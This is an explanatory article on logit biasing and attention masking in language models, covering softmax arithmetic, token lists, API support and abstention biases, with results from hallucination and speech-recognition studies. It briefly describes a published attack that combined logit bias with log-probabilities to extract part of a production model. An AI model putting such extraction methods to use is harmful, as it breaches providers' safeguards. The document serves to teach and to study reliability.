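# Logit biasing and attention masking in language models, and their effect on hallucination

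## How a model chooses its next word, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Whoever runs the trained model can change what it writes without changing the weights, by intervening in the computation. Logit biasing raises or lowers the scores the model gives to particular words before it picks one. Attention masking stops the model from reading chosen parts of its input. Either can help make a model follow a format, keep it from using a misleading document, or make it decline questions it would get wrong. An attacker can use the same tools to make it state falsehoods. Most of the errors at issue are hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the model's source material does not support.

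### From input text to the next token

A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The paper's English–German translation system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that gradually change them.

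Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. For every position, the layer computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. It then scores how well the current position's query matches the key of each position it may use. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a memory searched by content, in which the weights select the addresses that match a request. An attention head is one such lookup with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in every layer so that different heads could capture different relations in the text.

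Text-generating transformers already use one attention mask. Each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, but not to later ones, because the later text does not yet exist during generation. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the match scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. Attention masking as an intervention applies the same method to positions the model could normally attend to, such as those in one of several documents in the prompt.

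After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies softmax again to turn the logits into probabilities, raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example of four tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent.

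Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so in the toy case it always returns the 64 percent token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the least likely of the four tokens turns up about once in fifty draws. Most systems let the user adjust these probabilities with a temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token to 87 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45 percent. Very improbable tokens can spoil a text when they are drawn, so many systems cut them off by keeping either a fixed number of top candidates or just enough to cover a set share of the probability. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for steering a model's tone, expresses this cut as a logit of minus infinity for every excluded token. Ordinary sampling settings therefore already apply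 a token mask, the extreme form of logit bias that makes a token impossible.

A logit bias is a number added to a token's logit at this last stage, before the next token is chosen. It changes only the logits of the tokens the operator names and leaves the earlier computation unchanged. An attention mask acts earlier, inside the layers, and changes the information the network uses to compute all the logits. The operator chooses which parts of the input to mask but doesn't directly control which tokens become more likely as a result. Both methods also affect later steps, because the chosen token is added to the input and every later prediction depends on it.

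### Faithful and false

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with an example of why "wrong answer" needs two definitions. A model is given a passage that names the previous holder of an office and is asked who holds it today. If the model copies the name from the passage, its answer is faithful to the passage but false, whereas if it supplies the newer name from memory, its answer is true but unsupported by the passage. If the question had asked who held the office according to the passage, the old name would have been both faithful and true.

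Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source the model was given. A model's output can lack both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. The summary contradicts its source, and if the article is accurate, the summary is also false. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction.

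*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) draws a slightly different distinction, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. In its example of an intrinsic hallucination, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

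This distinction matters when choosing an intervention. If an operator masks the outdated passage in the office-holder case, the model must rely on its memory. If that memory is current, the answer becomes more factual, but it is no longer based on the document. Increasing attention to the passage would have the opposite effect. A claim that a method "reduces hallucination" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard, because the standard for a summarizer differs from that for a news assistant.

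### Forced output

An ordinary hallucination comes from the model's own probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that because birthdays follow no pattern, a model cannot work out a date it has barely seen. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Later training doesn't fix this, they argue, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

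The three dates differed, so probably no single date was much more likely than the others. "Preferred" here means that the model was more likely to give some date than to abstain, that is, to decline to answer. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor remedy, since even greedy decoding might well have returned the same wrong birthday three times. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) argues that, in industrial uses, a lower temperature makes outputs more repeatable but cannot prevent errors that come from missing or wrong associations in the weights.

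A model's preferred answer may have low certainty, and the model can make high-certainty errors even on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified trivia questions that each of three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could answer reliably. They then reworded the prompts until errors appeared on those same questions. Between 9 and 43 percent of the resulting hallucinations had high certainty.

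A forced output, by contrast, appears because an intervention left the model little or no alternative, and it may have been very improbable otherwise. In the toy vocabulary above, a token mask that removes three of the four candidates makes the remaining one certain, whichever it is. The mask changes little if that token already had a 64 percent probability. If it had a 2 percent probability, the operator has in effect chosen the word, and a false sentence built on it is almost no evidence of what the model would have generated without the mask.

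*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) measures the difference between a nudge and a forced output by running the unmodified model on the same preceding text and recording how far the bias shifted the log-probability of the generated token. In the toy case, forcing the 2 percent token shifts its natural-log probability by about 4.0, compared with 0.45 for the 64 percent token. The scale is continuous, so any boundary between a nudge and a forced output is a convention. A researcher who reports false statements under an intervention should at least report how probable they were before it.

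*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how 19 open models continue after a forced word. The models answered simple factual questions by greedy decoding, and each time one wrote "the", the test replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe". The model then had to continue from the altered text, just as it would after a token mask that permitted only that word. Surprisal, which measures how improbable each emitted token was, rose over the following tokens in all 19 models. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 percent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, but 12 to 48 percent still gave the correct answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra.

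Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. When a model did mention the odd word, it usually invented a cause. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, apologized for having written "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say. Cetoli forced the word, but the model generated the explanation itself, so the explanation is an ordinary hallucination. An altered answer can therefore contain both forced errors and hallucinations, sometimes in one sentence, and telling them apart requires a record of where the intervention acted. The models tested had at most about 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest systems.

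Asking the model is not a reliable substitute for that record. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Claude models to reply with a random word, then asked whether the word was intended. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. But when the researchers had also planted the word's internal representation in the network's earlier activations, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

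A model's next-token probabilities partly reflect whether it wrote the preceding text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how models continue their own text and text from elsewhere. Entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, was three to four times lower on a model's own writing. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and those of other models was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Forced text may therefore disturb a large model in ways that a test on a small one would miss.

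### Steering frozen models since 2019

The idea of changing a model's output without changing its weights predates the concern with hallucination. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) paired a frozen GPT-2 with a small attribute model that scored text for a topic or sentiment. At each step, they computed the gradient of that score, the direction of change that would raise it fastest, and shifted the network's stored keys and values in that direction before choosing the next token. Setting the strength of the shift to zero restored the original model. Without constraints, the method drifted into improbable and broken text, so they added terms that pulled the output back towards the unmodified probabilities.

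Later methods left the inside of the network alone. *GeDi* (2020) used one model, trained to write text of a given class, to guide the generation of another. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a predictor to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the completed text would have a wanted property, and multiplied each candidate token's probability by that estimate. They tried it on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, where the model had to supply a second line that rhymed, scanned and ended a sentence. Plain GPT-2 never succeeded, a fine-tuned version managed 21 percent and FUDGE 44 percent, at some cost in grammar. (Shakespeare scored 45, a sign of how narrow the automatic checker was.)

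DExperts closely resembles later forms of logit biasing, more so than the other methods. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an "expert" model on inoffensive comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. They subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added a multiple of the difference to the logits of a frozen GPT-2. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52 to 13 percent. The method also worked on a small GPT-3 model through an interface that exposed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

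These experiments targeted tone, topic and form, and success at controlling those is weak evidence that the text is true. One of Dathathri and colleagues' samples, steered towards science, begins with the potato, then mentions recent reports of its "many harmful health issues" and researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The sample is fluent and on topic, but the method does not check whether the reports exist. Huang therefore does not count a change in sentiment or style as evidence that a model's output has become more factual.

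Huang's November 2026 review covers 116 works and sorts the methods by what they change. Huang writes that work on controllable generation ran alongside a separate effort to supply models with retrieved documents, and that by 2023–2024 researchers were choosing where to intervene for the same task.

| Family | What the method changes | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Input evidence | The passages and search results the model receives | 11 |
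| Token scores | The logits or probabilities of the next token | 23 |
| Internal states | Activations or attention inside the network | 48 |
| Claim revision | Statements in a finished draft | 5 |
| Answer policy | Whether to answer, and how much to assert | 3 |

The remaining 26 works are benchmarks, surveys and other background. Huang selected the corpus with an emphasis on activation steering, which edits a network's internal vectors, so the number of works on internal states (48) doesn't measure that family's share of the field.

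Huang classifies a method by what it corrects, so logit biasing belongs under token scores, while attention masking can fall under several categories. If a method masks attention heads only to produce a weakened prediction for comparison, it counts under token scores, because the comparison selects the token. Applying the same mask in the model's ordinary run counts as a change to internal states. Huang discusses masking unreliable words in a retrieved passage alongside retrieval itself. This technique's success depends on identifying the unreliable words correctly.

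## Adding a bias to token scores, step by step

To bias a token, the operator adds a number b to its logit z before the software picks the next token:

z' = z + b

In the softmax, where a token's probability p is its share of the sum of all the e^z terms, this addition becomes a multiplication. Adding b multiplies the token's own term by e^b and leaves the others alone, so its odds against any unbiased token (the ratio of the two probabilities) grow by a factor of e^b. The sum grows too, because it includes the biased term. As a share of the old sum, the biased token now contributes p e^b and all the other tokens together still contribute 1 − p. The new probability is therefore

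p' = p e^b / (1 − p + p e^b)

Take four tokens with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and add 3 to the third.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after bias | Probability after bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.01 |

Since e^3 is about 20, the third token goes from 0.14 to 2.7 times as likely as the first. The first token is still 2.7 times as likely as the second, because the bias reduces the probabilities of all the unbiased tokens by the same proportion.

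To reach a target probability q, an operator can solve the formula for the bias: b = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the third token to 50 percent takes a bias of about 2.3, and raising it to 99 percent takes about 6.9. The same formulas hold for a group of tokens that all receive the same bias, with p as their combined probability. Adding the same bias to the entire vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

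The rule contains no term for truth, so if the third token begins an answer, a bias of +3 makes that answer the most likely one whether it is true or false.

### From a word to a list of tokens

The bias applies to tokens, so an operator who wants to bias a word first has to look up its token numbers in the tokenizer of the exact model. An OpenAI help article, whose code still uses GPT-3.5, gives an example with the prompt "Once upon a". The likely next word is "time", which has two entries in the vocabulary, token 2435 for the bare word and token 640 for the word with a space in front. A bias of −100 on both tokens banned the word and changed the whole continuation to "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of Poe's "The Raven".

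The article's next example tries to keep pots out of a recipe by banning only one token, number 1787, for "pot". If that is the form without a leading space, the model can still write the word in the middle of a sentence, where a space nearly always precedes it. A user describes what looks like the same problem in *Logitbias not working properly for chatcompletions api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user banned token 15836, for "AI", and suggested testing the ban by asking the assistant to introduce itself and checking whether "AI" still appears. A second token with a leading space would explain why the word still appeared, though the interface could also have ignored the bias.

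A fuller list for "time" would include "Time", "TIME" and "times", each with and without the space. Even then, the model can assemble the word from smaller pieces, such as "t" and "ime". Banning a token makes these rare spellings more likely, because the remaining tokens share its probability in proportion to what they already had. If the usual token had 98 percent and an odd spelling had 1 percent, banning the usual token raises the odd spelling to 50 percent.

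An interface may limit how many tokens a list can bias. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's interface accepted biases on at most 300 tokens per request. An operator also can't reuse a list after switching models, because models can number their tokens differently. Carlini and colleagues report that GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while published code for a GPT-5 chat model biases token 168394, which is outside GPT-4's range. A number that exists in both vocabularies may stand for unrelated text, in which case the bias will act on the wrong word.

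Banning a piece of a word can also block unrelated words that contain it. Suppose a tokenizer builds "Potsdam" from "Pot" and "sdam", and a cooking assistant is banned from using "Pot". Someone asks it where Truman, Stalin and Churchill met in July 1945. The model cannot start "Potsdam" in the usual way, so it may name Yalta, where an earlier conference took place. Banning "sdam" instead could be worse, because the model would write "Pot" and then have to finish the name some other way, possibly producing a place that doesn't exist. In both cases the model might have answered correctly without the ban, but the operator would see what looks like an ordinary hallucination.

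Synonyms also limit the method, because a list of tokens can't cover every wording of a claim. According to OpenAI's article, a recipe with "pot" banned might mention a saucepan instead, which is what the cook wanted. But if an operator bans "approved" to stop a false claim about a drug, the model can write "authorized" instead, and the claim is still false.

### How large a bias

OpenAI's article also describes a recipe site where the word "microwave" should appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce it, 10 produced it too often, and the article settles on 5. The formula shows why the usable range is narrow. Suppose "microwave" has a 5 percent probability at a point where the recipe names an appliance, and a probability of one in a million at each of 300 other steps.

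| Bias | Probability where the word fits | Expected stray uses in 300 other steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 13% | 0.001 |
| +5 | 89% | 0.04 |
| +10 | 99.9% | 6 |

(These figures treat the steps separately. In a real text, one stray "microwave" changes the probabilities of everything after it.)

The right bias depends on the token's starting probability, which varies from prompt to prompt, so a developer has to find it by trial. It also depends on the decoding method. In the four-token example, the third token trails the first by 2. Under greedy decoding, a bias of 1.9 on the third token has no effect, while a bias of 2.1 makes the model choose it every time. Under sampling, the same change in bias raises its probability from 39 to 44 percent. A developer who tunes a bias with greedy decoding and then deploys the system with sampling will see different behaviour from the same bias.

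When a model answers factual questions with greedy decoding, a constant bias acts as a threshold. If the model answers "yes" or "no" and the operator adds 2 to the score of "no", every "yes" that led by less than 2 becomes "no", whether or not "yes" was correct. Accuracy improves only if most of the changed answers were wrong, and the operator can learn that only by testing questions with known answers. A bias towards "I don't know" works through the same kind of threshold.

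Software can apply the bias before or after dividing the logits by the temperature, and the order changes the result. At a temperature of 0.5, the +3 bias gives the third token a probability of 87 percent if the software adds it before dividing, and 24 percent if it adds it afterwards. The order also matters when the software discards improbable tokens. If it discards the third token by setting its logit to minus infinity before applying the bias, adding 3 has no effect and the token stays impossible. An operator who moves a working bias from one program to another should therefore check the order of operations as well as the token numbers.

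### When the bias applies

A constant bias adds the same number at every step of the reply, which causes errors when the operator meant it for only one step. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wants a chat model to return JSON, a format for structured data, without wrapping it in a code block. The developer's request bans the token for the three backticks that open such a block and the token for the label "json". These bans are needed only at the start of the reply, but they apply until the end. If the JSON had to contain a file name ending in "json", the model might have to misspell it or choose another name.

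A large positive bias fails more visibly. If one token wins at every step, the model repeats it until it reaches the length limit. For example, adding 100 to the score of "Yes" to get an affirmative opening will fill the whole reply with "Yes". Carlini and colleagues caused this repetition on purpose because each repeated token gave them another prediction to measure.

The remedy is a bias that depends on the text so far. In software that the operator controls, a short function can read the text at each step and return the biases for the next token. It might favour "Yes" at the first position only, or penalize "sdam" only in certain contexts. This is harder with an interface that accepts only one fixed set of biases. The operator can limit the biased request to a single token and then send a second, unbiased request that includes that token, but the model may start a new turn instead of continuing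 the sentence.

Some familiar settings, such as the frequency penalty, are biases of this kind. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes this penalty as a number between −2 and 2, with positive values lowering a token's chances according to how often it has already appeared. If the software subtracts the penalty once for each earlier use, a setting of 1 divides a token's odds by about 20 after three uses. A short biography repeats the subject's name and perhaps a year, so a setting meant to prevent repetitive prose could push the model towards a different year.

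FUDGE and DExperts, the 2021 steering methods, also recompute their biases at every step. FUDGE multiplies probabilities, which is equivalent to adding a logarithm to each logit. Unlike a fixed list of tokens, both methods can respond to context, but they need extra computation at each step, and their results depend on the quality of the model that supplies the bias.

A token mask is a bias of minus infinity. It can be constant, as in a list of banned words, or change with the text, as when software enforces a grammar or schema. A bias of −100 has nearly the same effect. It divides a token's odds by about 10^43, so a probability of 99.9999 percent falls to around 4 in 10^38. The two differ if the operator applies them to every token, because equal biases of −100 cancel out and leave the probabilities unchanged, while masks leave no token to choose.

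Masking the most likely token can also produce a confident error. In the four-token example, masking the first token raises the second from 24 to 67 percent. If the first token began the right answer and the second a wrong one, a reader who saw only the new probabilities would conclude that the model favoured the wrong answer two to one.

### Inspecting the output

To tell whether the bias caused a strange reply, the operator needs to run the same prompts without it. The operator should look for the target word in every spelling, then for damage elsewhere, such as misspelled names, repeated words and sentences with unnatural endings. Some prompts should be unrelated to the purpose of the bias, because a test set containing only recipes would not reveal the problem with Potsdam.

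An operator can check the bias more exactly if the interface returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. The operator sends the same prompt with and without the bias and, at the first step of each run, subtracts the log-probability of an unbiased token from that of the biased one. If the interface reports probabilities after biasing and at a temperature of 1, the bias should raise this difference by exactly b. If the difference doesn't change, that suggests the interface either did not apply the bias or reports probabilities from before it.

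When log-probabilities are unavailable, the operator can run a cruder test by giving one harmless token a bias of +100 and capping the reply at ten tokens. If the bias works, the reply should be that token repeated ten times.

### Who can use it in late 2026

In late November 2026, OpenAI still documented a logit bias for its Chat Completions interface. The user lists token IDs in a request and gives each a value from −100 to 100, which the system adds to that token's logit before sampling. According to OpenAI, values between −1 and 1 slightly lower or raise the chance that a token is selected, while values near −100 ban it and values near 100 make it the only choice. OpenAI also warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer.

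Many of those models don't support logit bias. In May 2026, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed it among the parameters that reasoning models do not support. Its page covers models from o1, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Even if these models supported it, a constant bias would suit them poorly if it also acted on their hidden reasoning. In one GPT-5 reply that Microsoft prints, more than half of the generated tokens (1,792 of 2,919) are hidden reasoning, which a banned word could disturb without the operator being able to inspect it.

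It is less clear whether the GPT-6 family accepts logit bias. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p (the setting that cuts off improbable tokens) and log-probabilities from their requests unless they switch reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't mention logit bias. OpenAI is unlikely to have kept it for a reasoning model after withdrawing the other sampling controls, but the only way to confirm this for a particular model is to send a trial request.

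OpenAI has also been moving developers to its newer Responses interface. As of late August 2026, OpenAI's reference page for that interface, *Create a model response*, listed temperature and top-p but no logit bias. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, can call tools only through Responses. Unless OpenAI has added the parameter since August, an agent that searches the web or runs code with these models cannot use a logit bias.

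Models without hidden reasoning have been more likely to accept a logit bias. A developer in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found by trial and error that one such model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted it. According to comments in the code with the two JSON bans, the bias worked only at a temperature of 0 or 1 and with top-p at 1. OpenAI's reference page doesn't mention these conditions, so the comments may describe a quirk of one model at one time.

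Providers had a security reason to restrict logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined it with log-probabilities to recover the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. They proposed removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, or limiting the number of biased requests for any one prompt. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack.

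None of these restrictions applies to someone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer. The logits are in that computer's memory, and a few lines of code can change them at any step. Existing software can make even that code unnecessary. For example, the documentation for mistral.rs, a program for serving such models, lists a logit-bias field on its *Create response endpoint* page. Some hosted services offer the field too. The chat interface of Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, accepts a map from tokens to numbers, as OpenAI's does.

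## Making "I don't know" more or less likely

A model that declines a question usually opens its reply with one of a few tokens, such as "Unknown", "Unfortunately" or the "I" of "I don't know". A positive bias on these tokens makes the model decline more often, so it fabricates fewer answers to questions it has no basis for answering, but also declines more questions it would have answered correctly. A negative bias makes it answer more often and has the opposite effect on both errors.

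### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divide the vocabulary into abstention tokens, which begin a refusal for lack of knowledge, and answering tokens, which are all the rest. They define the commit-abstain margin at the first position of the reply:

margin = highest answering logit − highest abstention logit

Under greedy decoding, the model begins an answer if the margin is zero or positive and a refusal if it is negative. Adding a bias b to every abstention token lowers the margin by b, so the model declines only the questions whose original margin was below b. A positive bias therefore changes the decision only where the original margin was between 0 and b. An operator can compute the margin from log-probabilities without seeing the logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both terms.

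For example, a model might have margins of −2, −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on six unanswerable questions, and 0.8, 1.5, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on six questions it would answer correctly.

| Bias | Fabrications (their margins) | Lost answers (their margins) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (0.5, 1, 2, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 2 (2, 4) | 1 (0.8) | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1 (4) | 2 (0.8, 1.5) | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 (0.8, 1.5, 3, 4) | 4 |

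No bias value brings the total below three errors, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a fabrication does three times as much harm as a lost answer, the total harm at the four settings is 12, 7, 5 and 4, counting each lost answer as 1, and the largest bias is best. If a lost answer does three times as much harm as a fabrication, the order reverses and a bias of 0 is the best of the four. A bias of 0.6 would be better, because it stops the fabrication with a margin of 0.5 and loses no answers. A negative bias would only do harm here, because there are no lost answers to recover. At −1.5, for example, the model would also answer the question with a margin of −1.

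Sampling makes this threshold gradual. At a temperature of 1, if one refusal token and one answer token hold nearly all the probability, the chance of a refusal is 1/(1 + e^(margin − b)), where b is the bias. A question whose margin is 1 above the bias still gets a refusal about 27 percent of the time.

The rule also covers only the first token. Nguyen and colleagues' list of 17 abstention tokens includes "I" and "Without", which can also begin answers such as "I believe it was 1947" and "Without a doubt". In their tests, which used no bias, the sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6 percent of the time, and in most of the exceptions the model started to answer and then abstained. The match could be worse under a large bias, which makes the model use openings it would not otherwise have used.

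### How far the two groups overlap

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 are about a passage that does not contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue require facts from several documents, one of which is missing.

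They measured how well the margin separates the two groups using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average was 0.811, with a low of 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 and a high of 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. The twelve questions above have an AUROC of 0.82, so the answerable and unanswerable ones overlap about as much as the groups did in a typical test.

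On average, the models still preferred to answer 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The figure was 11 percent for Qwen 9B and 41 percent for Gemma 4B. With no bias, the models also declined about 29 percent of the answerable questions.

A single bias cannot remove both errors, because it lowers every margin by the same amount and leaves the questions in the same order. In the example, one unanswerable question has a margin of 4 and one answerable question has a margin of 0.8. To decline the first and answer the second, the bias would have to be both above 4 and no higher than 0.8, which is impossible. A single bias can separate the two groups perfectly only if every unanswerable margin is below every answerable one. The AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so a single bias cannot raise it.

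However, a constant bias can correct a badly placed threshold. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B had a good AUROC of 0.875 but made the right decision only 62 percent of the time. It declined 74 percent of the answerable questions and answered fewer than 2 percent of the unanswerable ones. A negative bias should recover many of those answers, though it would also cause a few fabrications. The same bias would do harm on KUQ, where this model already answered 35 percent of the unanswerable questions.

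A bias that works well for one model doesn't carry over to another. When the models wrongly answered unanswerable questions, the average margin was about 1.5 for Qwen 9B and 11.8 for Gemma 4B. A bias of 2 could reverse many of Qwen's errors while hardly affecting Gemma's.

### What a larger bias costs

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried biases from 0.5 to 10 on LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. In their version of the UNK-VQA benchmark, each question has four lettered options, including "Unanswerable" in a random position. The token to bias therefore changes from question to question, so a fixed list of biases would not work.

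| Bias | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| 0.5 | 32.8% | 37.1% | 34.8 |
| 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| 3 | 23.7% | 64.9% | 34.7 |
| 4 | 16.5% | 77.1% | 27.2 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 88.4% | 16.6 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

The harmonic mean of two rates is low if either rate is low, so a model that declines everything scores zero. The best setting was a bias of 2, which gained about 21 points on the unanswerable questions and lost 8 on the answerable ones. Even at that setting, the model answered fewer than a third of the answerable questions correctly. A written instruction to decline when the image did not support an answer acted like a very large bias. The model then declined 93.8 percent of the unanswerable questions but answered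 only 6.1 percent of the answerable ones correctly.

Fabrications are easier to count accurately in speech recognition, because any words transcribed from a recording without speech are made up. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) studies Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which often writes fluent sentences when given silence or music. Whisper's counterpart to "I don't know" is the token that ends the transcript, which leaves the transcript empty if it comes first.

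Without a logit bias, Whisper-small hallucinated text for 96.2 percent of 630 clips without speech. Adding 5 to the end token's logit cut this to 24.3 percent, but 7.4 percent of the 430 clips containing speech then had empty transcripts.

Counting empty transcripts understates the loss, because the bias also acts at every later step and can cut a transcript short. The researchers counted words on a separate set of 600 clips, which they used only after settling on their methods.

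| Bias on the end token | Invented words per minute of non-speech | Deleted words per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 34.6 |

Raising the bias from 5 to 6 removed fewer than 4 additional invented words per minute and deleted another 17 real ones. Borodin and colleagues combine the two columns into one error score by giving deleted words a weight that reflects both how harmful they are and how common speech is in the recordings. By these figures, a bias of 5 scores better than no bias only if that weight is below about 1.4. The weight for a medical dictation service, whose recordings are mostly speech, would probably be well above that.

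The losses may also be greater for some speakers than for others. The researchers also trained the weights that produce the end token's score, which cut invented text much more than adding a constant did. This version returned nothing for 8 percent of clean speech clips, 39 percent of accented ones and 43 percent of those with heavy background noise. They did not report the same breakdown for the constant bias.

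Other speech recognizers responded differently. In a smaller test, a bias of 8 on Canary-1B removed all invented text and left the word error rate, which measures transcription mistakes, almost unchanged at about 7 percent. The margins of its speech and non-speech clips barely overlapped, so a constant bias could separate them. OWSM v3.1 separated the two almost as well at the first step, but a bias of 10 raised its error rate from 8 to 21 percent because the end token cut off real speech. Applying the bias only at the first step should avoid most of that increase.

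### Choosing a bias without trial runs

Under greedy decoding, an operator who records the margins once can work out the first token for any bias without running the model again. Borodin and colleagues tested how well this predicts complete outputs. They used the first-step margins to predict the bias at which each system would produce missed and false abstentions about equally often, then ran the system to measure the actual balance point.

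| System | Task | Predicted bias | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | Speech recognition | 8 | 8 |
| OWSM v3.1 | Speech recognition | 10 | 9 |
| NLLB-200 | Translation | 3.5 | 6 |
| MarianMT | Translation | 9.5 | 3 |

The method worked for speech but failed for translation, where the inputs without a message were empty strings, punctuation and random characters. The two translation errors went in opposite directions, so no simple correction would fix both. With MarianMT, a bias of 10, close to the predicted 9.5, left 13 percent of real sentences with no translation and cut the relative length of the output from 97 to 8 percent. The paper doesn't establish why the predictions failed. One possible cause is that the bias kept acting after the first step. Another is that the translation systems used their own decoding procedures, to which the greedy rule may not apply.

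In theory, there is one case in which a constant is exactly right. Suppose the margin correctly states the log-odds that an input contains a message, and only the share of message-free inputs differs between training and use. The right bias is then the change in the log-odds of that share:

b = ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁))

where s₁ is the share in training and s₂ the share in use. If it rises from 10 to 50 percent, the bias should be ln 9, or about 2.2. Borodin and colleagues checked this by training Whisper's end token on mixtures with different shares of non-speech. The theory predicts that the learned preference for ending should rise by 1 for each unit of log-odds. The pooled estimate was 1.29, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 1.65 and large differences between model sizes. The formula therefore points in the right direction, but an operator still needs labelled examples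 from the intended use to set the size.

### Signals that vary with the question

A method can do better than a constant bias only if it uses information that changes how the questions are ranked. On the same Whisper-small clips, Borodin and colleagues compared the bias with separate detectors that decide whether to transcribe a clip. They set each detector to reject at most 10 percent of the real speech.

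| Method | Non-speech clips with invented text |
|---|---|
| Bias of 5 on the end token | 24.3% |
| Whisper's own no-speech score | 4.3% |
| FireRedVAD, a separate voice detector | 1.3% |
| Classifier reading Whisper's internal state | 0.0% |

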